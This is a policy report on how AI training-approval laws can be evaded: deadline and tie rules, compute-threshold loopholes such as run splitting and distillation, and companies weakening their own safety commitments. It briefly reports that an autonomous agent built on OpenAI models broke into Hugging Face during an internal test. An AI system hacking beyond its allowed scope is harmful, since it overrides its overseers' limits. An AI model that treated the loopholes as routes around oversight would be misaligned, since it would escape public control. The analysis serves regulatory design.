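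Congress had foreseen such ties. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that a deadlock at FERC was not a decision, so opponents had nothing to appeal. Wilkins and Rao describe how Congress fixed this in 2018. A tie now counts as an order accepting the change, opponents can challenge that order, and every commissioner must put their views on the record. The same applies if the commission has too few members to hold a valid vote.

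That still leaves opponents in an awkward position. A court usually asks whether an agency's reasoning supports its decision, but after a tie the agency has given two contradictory sets of reasons. In *Commissioner Allison Clements Statement*, Clements complained that none of the commissioners who backed the market had explained why the protests against it should fail. Danly's statement defends the plan at length, but he also wrote that a commissioner's statement is only an opinion.

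Before they could go to court, opponents of the market had to ask FERC for a rehearing. If FERC doesn't respond to such a request within 30 days, the request counts as denied, not approved. Silence would therefore have favoured the utilities at both stages. The rule also helps objectors, because it lets them go to court after 30 days even if FERC never answers.

In this case FERC did respond, and rejected the requests as two days late. As Wilkins and Rao recount, the court found in 2023 that the requests had arrived on time, because the deadlines had fallen on a weekend and two public holidays. When the court sent the dispute back to FERC, the market had already been open for eight months.

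The tie may not have changed the outcome. According to Danly, the chairman, Richard Glick, had voted no largely because of a clause that would have made the agreement harder for FERC to alter later. Six weeks after the plan took effect, the utilities proposed to narrow that clause, and FERC unanimously approved the amendment. A majority of commissioners had meanwhile approved the transmission rules the market needed. The court found fault with those rules in 2023, but FERC later reaffirmed them unanimously, according to Utility Dive.

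With a fifth commissioner or more negotiation, FERC would probably have approved the market with the narrower clause. Before trading began in November 2022, the utilities gave up most of what Glick had objected to, so the tie seems to have made little lasting difference.

The utilities could amend their agreement after it took effect, but a training run would be harder to correct. If a tied vote let a developer train a model, the developer would already have the weights by the time the board agreed on conditions. Some of the proposed approvers could realistically tie. ControlAI's commission, for example, would limit how many seats either party could hold, so a single vacancy might leave it evenly divided.

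### When both sides want to wait

A deadline is meant to protect the applicant from a slow approver, but it protects no one if both sides agree to ignore it, as a power company and two states did for years over a group of dams on the Klamath River.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that later heard the electricity case, ruled on the dispute in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019). FERC licenses hydropower dams, but under the Clean Water Act the state must first certify that a project will meet its water-quality standards. If the state doesn't act on a request within a reasonable time, and at most a year, it loses its right to decide and FERC can license the project without the certificate. Congress wrote this limit to stop states from holding up federal licences indefinitely.

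The dams' licence expired in 2006. Their owner, PacifiCorp, asked California and Oregon for certificates that year and kept the dams running on temporary one-year licences. Bringing the old dams up to modern environmental standards would probably have cost more than it was worth, so the company wanted to take the lower ones out of service. In 2010, the company, the two states and other groups agreed on a plan to do this, but it depended on federal money that never came. The agreement also required PacifiCorp to withdraw and refile its requests whenever necessary to keep the one-year limit from expiring, so each year it sent a one-page letter withdrawing and resubmitting the same request.

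The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation is downstream of the dams, was not part of the agreement. In 2012 it asked FERC to rule that the states had run out of time. FERC called the delay regrettable but refused, reasoning that each letter was a new request that restarted the one-year deadline. In January 2019 the court held that PacifiCorp had never made a new request, and that both states had lost their say over the project. Troutman's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case* reports that the Supreme Court let the ruling stand that December.

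The Klamath agreement was unusual, but long waits for certificates were common. When the parties filed their briefs, 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state's certificate, and four had been waiting more than ten years.

The annual letters were procedural evasion under the test used here, because FERC was entitled to decide on the licence but couldn't do so while the certificates were pending. Oddly, FERC defended the arrangement in court.

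PacifiCorp could wait because its dams kept running. An AI developer that could keep training under an old permit while its renewal was pending could wait too, but one seeking permission to start its first large run would be in a hurry. Even so, it might agree to refile if the approver threatened to refuse otherwise. On day 89 in the example, the office could offer each of the last three developers that choice, and all three would probably refile and wait longer.

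The Hoopa ruling might not prevent this. The court dealt only with a company that had resubmitted an identical request under a written agreement, and it declined to say how different a request must be to count as new. A developer could easily make its request different by adding data or a few hundred chips to the training plan. The approver could also refuse the application and invite the developer to try again, as another appeals court suggested to state agencies that feared having to decide too early. Deemed approval would then work much like deemed refusal, except that the approver would have to issue the refusal itself and might have to defend it in court.

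It also took an outsider to enforce the deadline, because neither the company nor the states wanted to. An AI statute would have to allow someone other than the developer and the approver to enforce its deadline, and the courts would have to be much quicker, since the tribe waited almost seven years for its answer.

### A late evaluator for AI models

OpenAI has proposed a deadline of this kind for the release of new models. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework*, published on 2 June 2026, it proposed that Congress require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The requirement would begin once CAISI had the staff and expertise for it. CAISI would have a fixed period to finish, and if it was late because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the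 developer could release the model without penalty.

On 18 June, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that reprints the framework and comments on each provision. Khan (2026) objects that "automatic permission" reverses the usual logic of precaution, since a model would be released because the evaluator was too busy to examine it. The requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded.

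Money is part of the problem. Khan estimates from the draft Great American AI Act that CAISI might get roughly $100 million a year. She thinks getting computing power would be easier than building secure facilities for classified work or hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay more. She would either fund CAISI well enough to keep up or change the silence rule, for example by giving a late evaluator a limited extension.

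Khan does see a case for OpenAI's design, which avoids making one government office a censor between a company and its customers. But under the framework CAISI could not block a release even if it finished on time and found something alarming. It could only recommend changes, after which the developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed the deadline, the public would therefore lose a warning and some time, but not a veto, because CAISI would never have had one. If a legislature copied the clause into a law on approval before training, a missed deadline would remove the approver's veto.

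The same would be true of a release gate with real power. Khan notes that eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic published a rival one in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. Developers gain more from a rule that treats silence as approval when the approver has more power to forbid.

In the example of the four applications, an extra 90 days under Khan's extension would move the deadline to day 180. The office would have finished three reviews by then, so one run would start unreviewed instead of three. A second extension would cover that one too. But if four new applications arrived every 90 days, each batch would bring 240 days of work to an office that can do only 90 in that time. The backlog would grow by 150 days each quarter, and no fixed extension would be long enough. The legislature would still have to decide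 what happens when the extension runs out.

Within a single scheme, the approver's silence can also have different effects before and during training. Under *Certified Safe*, a run cannot begin if the Board stays silent, but once it has begun, it apparently continues unless the Board halts it.

That could matter when a checkpoint shows that a model is much more capable than the developer predicted. If this happened a third of the way through a run of ten or eleven weeks, like the GPT-4-sized one described earlier, about seven weeks would remain. A Board that needed 60 days to study the new evidence would decide after the run had ended, unless it had ordered a pause first.

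## Keeping a training run outside the requirement

A developer can avoid needing approval by arranging its work so that no part of it meets the law's definition of a covered run. This doesn't require changing the law or relying on a slow or silent approver. How easy it is depends on what the law adds together when it counts training compute.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) covers four techniques for making models more capable with less counted compute. It examines whether the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order would count the compute each technique uses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws and federal bills have kept its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and any approval law that used this threshold could have the same loopholes.

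### Run splitting

Suppose a developer needs approval for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. It trains a model from random weights with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, saves the weights and stops. A month later it loads them and trains for another 4 × 10²⁵, then does the same again later. Each stage is well below the threshold, but the finished model was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total.

The pauses barely set the developer back, since it can resume training from saved weights. A developer that splits its run still uses as much compute as before, whereas shrinking the run to stay under the threshold generally produces a less capable model.

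The counting rule determines whether this developer needs permission. The table's totals are in units of 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 10.

| What the law counts | Total after each stage | When approval is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | 4, 4, 4 | Never |
| Pre-training only, if stages 2 and 3 pass as fine-tuning | 4, 4, 4 | Never |
| Fine-tuning of at least 3, but only on a model already covered | 4, 4, 4 | Never |
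| Fine-tuning that exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute | 4, 8, 12 | Before stage 3 |
| All compute that went into the weights | 4, 8, 12 | Before stage 3 |
| All compute the developer plans to use | 12 from the start | Before stage 1 |

The third rule comes from California's vetoed SB 1047. One clause covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Both later stages are big enough, but neither starts from a covered model, so the clause doesn't apply. The state would have had to rely on the bill's main clause, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and argue that this threshold applied to the total for all stages.

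Pistillo and Villalobos recommend the 15 per cent rule. They chose the figure because a language model showed a statistically significant improvement, of about 2 per cent, once fine-tuning reached 14.4 per cent of the initial training compute. Stage 2 uses as much compute as stage 1, so it counts. But a regulator would have to add up all the fine-tuning before applying the test. If it judged each round separately, the developer could follow stage 1 with eleven rounds of 14 per cent each and reach 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations with no round large enough to count.

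European law adds up compute across the stages of training. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, cumulative compute includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats anything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of that model's life, so a pause doesn't reset the count. California's SB 53 likewise adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run.

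However, a running total catches the split run late. By the time the developer has to apply, it has done two-thirds of the training, and no approver has seen the resulting weights. Counting planned compute avoids this, and *Certified Safe* has developers report that figure before they begin. But a developer could claim it had planned only the first stage and decided on the others later. The approver would need chip reservations or budgets to prove otherwise, so it would want the running total as a fallback.

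A company could also train three separate models with 4 × 10²⁵ operations each and sell them as one product that sends each request to the most suitable model. A cumulative rule would count only 4 × 10²⁵ operations for each model unless it covered whole systems. Three small models would probably be less capable than one large one, though, so in this case the company would give up some of the capability it wanted.

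A developer could also give each stage of training to a different subsidiary. The June draft of the Great American AI Act includes affiliates when measuring a developer's size, according to ArentFox Schiff. An approval law could likewise combine the compute used by a developer and its affiliates.

### Building on an existing model

Suppose company A publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and company B downloads it and trains it with another 2 × 10²⁵. The resulting model has been trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in total, more than either company used. A finished its work before B was involved, so if anyone has to apply, it must be B.

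B's addition is 22 per cent of the original compute, so B needs approval under the 15 per cent rule. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. That one-third limit makes sense where the original provider already has duties, but in an approval law it would let a company add up to a third more compute, without approval, to a model whose original developer had stopped just below the threshold.

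The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would apply to companies that "substantially modify" advanced systems for interstate or foreign commerce, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. This would cover B if the bill counts A's compute toward the total.

Heim and Koessler object to counting such additions because developers fine-tune the same model many times, often in companies far removed from the original one, and each would have to measure the total again. A minimum percentage would largely solve this problem. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest case of fine-tuning they knew of took around 14 per cent of pre-training compute, so few ordinary customers would reach 15 per cent. B would still need to know how much compute A had used, so the law would have to require A to publish the figure with the weights.

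Model expansion is harder to count. A developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it, instead of training a large model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute, and they want regulators to allow for the saving. If an expanded model used 4 × 10²⁵ operations in all, it would be equivalent to a model trained from scratch with 5 × 10²⁵ operations if the saving were 20 per cent, or 1.7 × 10²⁶ if it were 76 per cent. The first figure is below the threshold and the second is well above it, so a developer couldn't tell whether it had to apply for approval. The estimates are rough partly because they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings.

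### Training on another model's outputs

In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher". The student doesn't contain the teacher's weights, so a rule that adds up the compute used to train a set of weights omits the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose training the teacher took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, generating the student's training text took 5 × 10²⁴, and training the student took 3 × 10²⁵. Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation, which brings the student's total to 3.5 × 10²⁵. If the teacher's own training also counted, the total would be 1.25 × 10²⁶, and the student would need approval.

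But then every small model trained on a large model's outputs would need approval, including a customer-service chatbot, and the regulator would count the same teacher again for each student. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead allow for the possibility that reusing a model cuts the compute a developer needs by up to about ten times. At the full allowance, this student counts as 3 × 10²⁶. Applying the full allowance to every developer would amount to setting a separate threshold of 10²⁵ for distilled models, which would at least be simple to administer.

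They are most concerned about cases where the teacher is also below the threshold. If the teacher was above it, an approver would already have examined the more capable of the two models, unless the student turned out better. With a teacher at 9 × 10²⁵, nobody outside the company would have reviewed either model.

### Moving compute from training to use

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it compute for longer on each answer. This computation, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged, so it involves no training run to approve.

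Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute usually cuts the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. Within limits, then, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁷. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

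The developer pays for the extra inference with every answer, which would make it prohibitively expensive for a popular chatbot. It would be much more affordable for a company that used the model privately on a few valuable problems, and a release gate might not cover that use either. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for inference when they calculate thresholds. But an approver deciding before training could only guess how much inference the model would use, because the developer can change the amount at any time afterwards.

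In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. Producing the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering a user, so a developer might label it inference and count only the adjustments as training. Recital 111 makes this difficult because it covers all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". A developer could instead release an early version, train it further, and argue that the further training did not happen "prior to deployment". The Commission treats later development as part of the same model's life, which should rule out most uses of this argument.

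### Calling the work research

A bill written for products may leave out models that a company is still developing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

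The incident behind the bill seems to fall outside both conditions. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal OpenAI test that used an unreleased model.

An exemption for unreleased models would do far more damage in an approval law. It would exempt every training run, because a run is research and development until the company releases the result. Lieu's bill also requires the operator to have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. That works for a power to shut down an established product, but no model has earned anything before its training begins.

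A narrower exemption, for universities or for safety research, would give companies a reason to set up partnerships that qualify. The simplest defence is to base the approval requirement on the size of the run, whatever its purpose. Legislators who want to help academic researchers could have the approver charge them lower fees or review their applications first.

### Moving the run abroad

An approval requirement has to apply to something the legislature can regulate, such as a data centre, a company or a sale. If it applies to data centres, a developer can rent chips in another country and bring the finished weights home. If it applies to companies, the developer can have a foreign affiliate do the training, though the law could treat affiliates as one company.

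The Hawley–Blumenthal bill works mainly by restricting deployment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it prohibits deployment "in interstate or foreign commerce", including open-source release, unless the developer complies. The bill would cover a model trained abroad when it reached American customers, but the model's weights would already exist by then.

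Congress could combine the two ideas by barring the sale of any model above the threshold unless the approver had agreed to the training before it began. A foreign developer that wanted American customers would have to apply in advance. Developers that did not need American customers could still train without approval, and so could companies that planned to use the model only in their foreign offices. Sanders and Casar would try to reach such runs through export controls and agreements with other countries.

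### Is compute still a good first filter?

The main reason for using compute is that a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler concede that estimates of risk and of a model's capabilities are better guides to danger, but these estimates are much harder to obtain.

Heim and Koessler don't think small errors in counting compute matter much. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 10 per cent error equals about 25 days of growth.

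An approval requirement can use compute as a first filter, as they recommend, if the threshold only decides who has to apply. They also accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, as long as the regulator can later lift any that prove unnecessary.

They also consider thresholds hard to circumvent, but their argument holds only for a given architecture and training algorithm, and distillation, expansion and heavy inference all change the method. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who complains that thresholds ignore many improvements that add nothing to training compute, and the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that companies will optimise their models to stay below the line "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Governor Newsom raised a similar doubt in his veto message on SB 1047, asking whether the law should be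 based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

Reinforcement learning has strengthened the case against the narrow version of the rule, which counts only pre-training. In July 2025 xAI presented Grok 4 as having used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, whereas fine-tuning typically added 1 per cent in 2024. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for each, the narrow rule would count only half of the 1.8 × 10²⁶ total, and the developer would not have to apply. Even a full count can rank a less capable model above a more capable one, since Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than the earlier and less capable GPT-4.5.

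A legal threshold mainly has to be easy to check and hard to manipulate. A rule that counts all compute does better on both than one that lets developers choose how to label their compute. Heim and Koessler object that scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so there is no empirical basis for adding other kinds. That is a good reason not to treat the total as a measure of capability, but the total can still serve as a legal threshold.

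Even counting all the compute used in training would miss improvements that add little compute. Heim and Koessler report that techniques applied after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶. Compute remains a reasonable way to find the largest runs, but a law that relied on compute alone would miss models like this one. *Certified Safe* gives the agency discretion to call in smaller runs, which would catch some of them.

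Other bills measure the developer or its equipment:

- The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by revenue and spending. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in qualifying expenditure. For a "very large" one the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Splitting a run makes no difference to these totals, but a company that spent $5 billion before selling anything would be in neither tier.
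- The AI Kill Switch Act looks at what the training would cost at American cloud prices, and sets the line at $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, a run of any given size will eventually drop below it.
- A bill before the U.S. Congress in 2023–24 defined a covered data centre as one with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a site of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days, so a developer could avoid the definition by using a smaller site for longer.

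### Who may change the definition

Any measure the law uses to decide which training runs need approval will have to be revised. LawAI, a legal research organisation, told a California policy group that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete as chips and algorithms improve. Whoever controls the revisions can change which runs need approval without changing the requirement itself.

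The AI Act counts floating-point operations, so a developer that trained a model with integer arithmetic could fall outside a literal reading of the threshold until someone amended it. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition, as Congress Docket summarises it, counts "integer or floating-point operations". Nearly all training used floating-point arithmetic when Heim and Koessler wrote, but they expected that this might change.

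Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. The resolution must pass both chambers and then get the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A committee chair could therefore hold up a new threshold as easily as a new bill. With Democrats about to control Congress and a Republican in the White House, agreement on a change in either direction would be hard to reach.

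If nobody acts, the threshold stays at 10²⁶. It can then become too loose, because better methods let developers train more dangerous models below it, and also too strict, because higher spending on compute pushes more runs above it and lengthens the approver's queue. The evaluation programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the duty would end with it.

The Secretary would also gain some of the proposer's power that Romer and Rosenthal described. Suppose a majority in Congress wants to raise the threshold from 10²⁶ to about 3 × 10²⁶, because too many runs now need review, and the Secretary wants 10²⁸. If Congress measures the difference in powers of ten, it would accept anything up to 10²⁷, which is about as far from its preferred figure as the current threshold is. The Secretary could therefore propose 10²⁷ and get it. Congress could write its own figure into an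 ordinary bill instead, but that bill would have to start again in committee.

According to Wilkins, H.R. 10538, the Sanders–Casar bill, would instead let the head of the new department redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changes. The law could then keep up with better methods, and nobody could block a needed change by leaving it off a calendar. But if the bill puts no limits on this power, a secretary who disliked the approval requirement could define "advanced" so narrowly that no planned run qualified, and one who wanted to stop the industry could define it broadly enough to cover almost everyone. Congress could reverse either decision only by passing a law, which the president who had appointed the secretary could veto.

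A developer that benefited from a narrower definition would not be evading the rule, because the rule would not cover its run. But if the department would have refused the run after examining it, redefining "advanced" would let the run go ahead without anyone having to defend an approval.

The EU has an intermediate arrangement. The Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states) objects in time. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, a new definition takes effect only if Congress approves it.

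An early draft of SB 1047 tried to make revision automatic. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As methods improved, the compute needed to meet this test would have fallen without a new vote. But developers would have had to predict benchmark results before training, and the final bill used fixed numbers that a state agency could update from 2027.

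Officials can also leave a definition unfinished. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but Khan notes that four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition. The Sanders–Casar pause would similarly depend on the word "advanced". Until someone defined it, a developer who wanted to start a run would have to guess whether a prosecutor would share the developer's reading of the word.

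## Acting before approval and rewriting the rule: the record of AI companies

AI companies have tried approval rules on themselves since at least 2021. They write the rule, choose who must sign off, and can change the definitions whenever they like. Under a law, a legislature and an approver would share those powers. The companies' record shows what can happen to a sign-off rule when waiting costs money, but it is weaker evidence of how they would behave if breaking the rule carried penalties.

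The two most important tactics here are acting before approval and changing the rule before it binds. In the first, a company goes ahead before the approver has decided, so that a refusal would waste money already spent or come too late to prevent anything. In the second, the company loosens a promise that is about to constrain it.

A developer that starts a training run before seeking approval can win over even an approver who reasons well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run costs $100 million and, if completed, would bring $150 million in benefits and $70 million in expected harm. An approver asked in advance should refuse, because the run would leave the world $20 million worse off. But if the developer has already spent $60 million, finishing costs only $40 million more and would leave the world $40 million better off than stopping. The approver should now say yes, even though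 the expected harm is still $70 million.

A fixed safety standard removes this advantage. If the rule forbids any run with an expected harm above $50 million, the approver must refuse such a run at both points, though the developer can still hope that the approver will back down.

### The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, builds products on OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they set up in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product, so the board had no say over training. They put GPT-4 through this review.

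In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India, months before the model's public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the two companies' joint board had not approved the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed to the newspaper that it had used an early version without the board's prior review.

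The New Yorker returned to the episode in April 2026, in an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft went ahead with the test although OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

That detail matters for judging whether procedure changed the outcome. If OpenAI was against the test, a proper review might well have stopped it or attached conditions. But the board might also have allowed the test, since it reviewed GPT-4 and the companies released the model. Either way, a later refusal could not have undone the exposure of users who had already tried the model. Little money was at stake in the test itself, and Microsoft's advantage came from timing.

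OpenAI's directors struggled to find out what the joint board had decided. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's account, which draws on insiders. In her account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors about the test in India.

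Hagey also reported a dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's legal department had said the new version didn't need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. This allegation, like the one about the three enhancements, rests on Hagey's reporting, whereas Microsoft confirmed the Indian test.

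An approval law could easily run into the GPT-4 Turbo problem. Developers constantly update their models, and somebody has to decide whether an update is different enough to need a fresh review. If the developer decides, it can avoid the approver without disobeying it. The problem with the three enhancements has a simpler fix, which is for the approver to publish its decisions or send them directly to everyone who relies on them.

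### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set out the protections each level needed. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could operate autonomously at a low level. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it became able to build stronger models before it was able to protect them.

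Under the procedure, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods), and at least every three months. The tests would trigger early, with a sixfold margin. If a model triggered them and the next level's protections weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training while it investigated. If the model was close to the next level, training would not resume until those protections were in place. If it had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

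Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This was a sensible defence against acting before approval, because a company that has budgeted for idle chips has less reason to treat a stopped run as a disaster. The governance commitments in version 3.0, from February 2026, include no equivalent promise.

The board of directors could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the directors, and has done so repeatedly.

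| Version | In force from | Main changes relevant to sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause; tests for ASL-4 to be ready before training ASL-3 models |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Up to six months between tests instead of three; wider exception for competition |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
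| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Promise to pause replaced by delays in limited circumstances |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust may request outside review and must approve the reviewers |

Some of these changes came just before the old text would have applied. According to Anthropic (2026), the company activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It had promised to have ASL-4 tests ready by then, but dropped that promise at the end of March. It also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May.

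Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. It said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and version 2.1 added a new threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On insiders, it argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that the weapons threat depended more on large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards. These may be good reasons, but an outside approver would have wanted to hear them before the changes took effect.

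In the closest example, Anthropic (2026) said on 10 February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold at which AI could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and more subjective. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case showing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

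Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one: AI that could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its finding. The rule it removed would have required more than these reports.

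### The company's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that one company can't make the industry safe by stopping. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic says this situation had not arisen yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic thus openly changed the rule before it became binding.

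Another reason the company gave was that capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. It also cited slow government action, and said that some of the protections needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for a company to build alone.

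Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reacted badly to the change at first and then warmed to it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they point out that the promise was never as firm as many people believed. Version 1.0 had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its protections if a competitor without equivalent protections was about to reach the same capabilities. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

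They also think the old rule rewarded the wrong behaviour. Crossing a threshold could mean a very expensive pause, so Anthropic had a reason to decide that its model hadn't crossed it. They would rather Anthropic admit that it won't stop alone than keep the promise on paper and find a way around it.

Their objections are serious, though. Breaking a public promise would have drawn attention, perhaps even from regulators, while a report in which the company admits high risk and justifies going ahead will draw less. Other companies may weaken their own policies and use Anthropic as an excuse. And if Anthropic believes that only collective action can work, Williams and Freund think it should push harder for regulation.

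*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a harsher account by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, reports that many informed outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any AI company's safety promises as worthless. The exception weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but Williams and Freund agree that the company let people believe the pause was binding.

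The rewrite doesn't meet this report's test for procedural evasion, because Anthropic's board was entitled to change the policy and approved the change openly. The weakness was in the policy's original design, which let the company release itself from its own promise. A statutory approval requirement would at least force a developer to persuade someone outside the company.

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has dealt with the risks well enough to go ahead. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky. The Trust can therefore say no, but only when the company uses that argument.

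Outside reviewers have less power. The policy requires them only if a model reaches the new, much higher research threshold and the company has significantly redacted its published risk report. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they get about 30 days to write a public commentary, but they can't stop anything. Since April, the Trust has been able to ask for a review in other cases and has had to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The board still decides on changes to the policy. Version 3.4, the fifth edition in under five months, took effect on 8 July.

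Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over everyone else and has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. It would then hold back until it could make a strong case for safety or lost the lead. The second is when every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic can't yet. Neither promise applies if a single careless rival is close behind, which is probably when the pressure to start a run would be greatest.

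### OpenAI stops, then restarts

OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 is good evidence that companies can stop without being made to, although Anthropic's rewrite suggests that they won't. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI halted the use of its most capable models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, though no approver had told it to. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it continue.

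The company also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training of a model called Astra. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI thought it might be dangerously good at hacking. On 7 August OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

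After the two weeks, the largest planned reinforcement-learning runs stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had tightened its monitoring and the isolation of its test systems, at what the company called great cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the delay to research.

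OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the company had restarted its large reinforcement-learning run four days earlier, on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI had written those requirements and judged that the run met them. The announcement does not mention needing any outside body's agreement.

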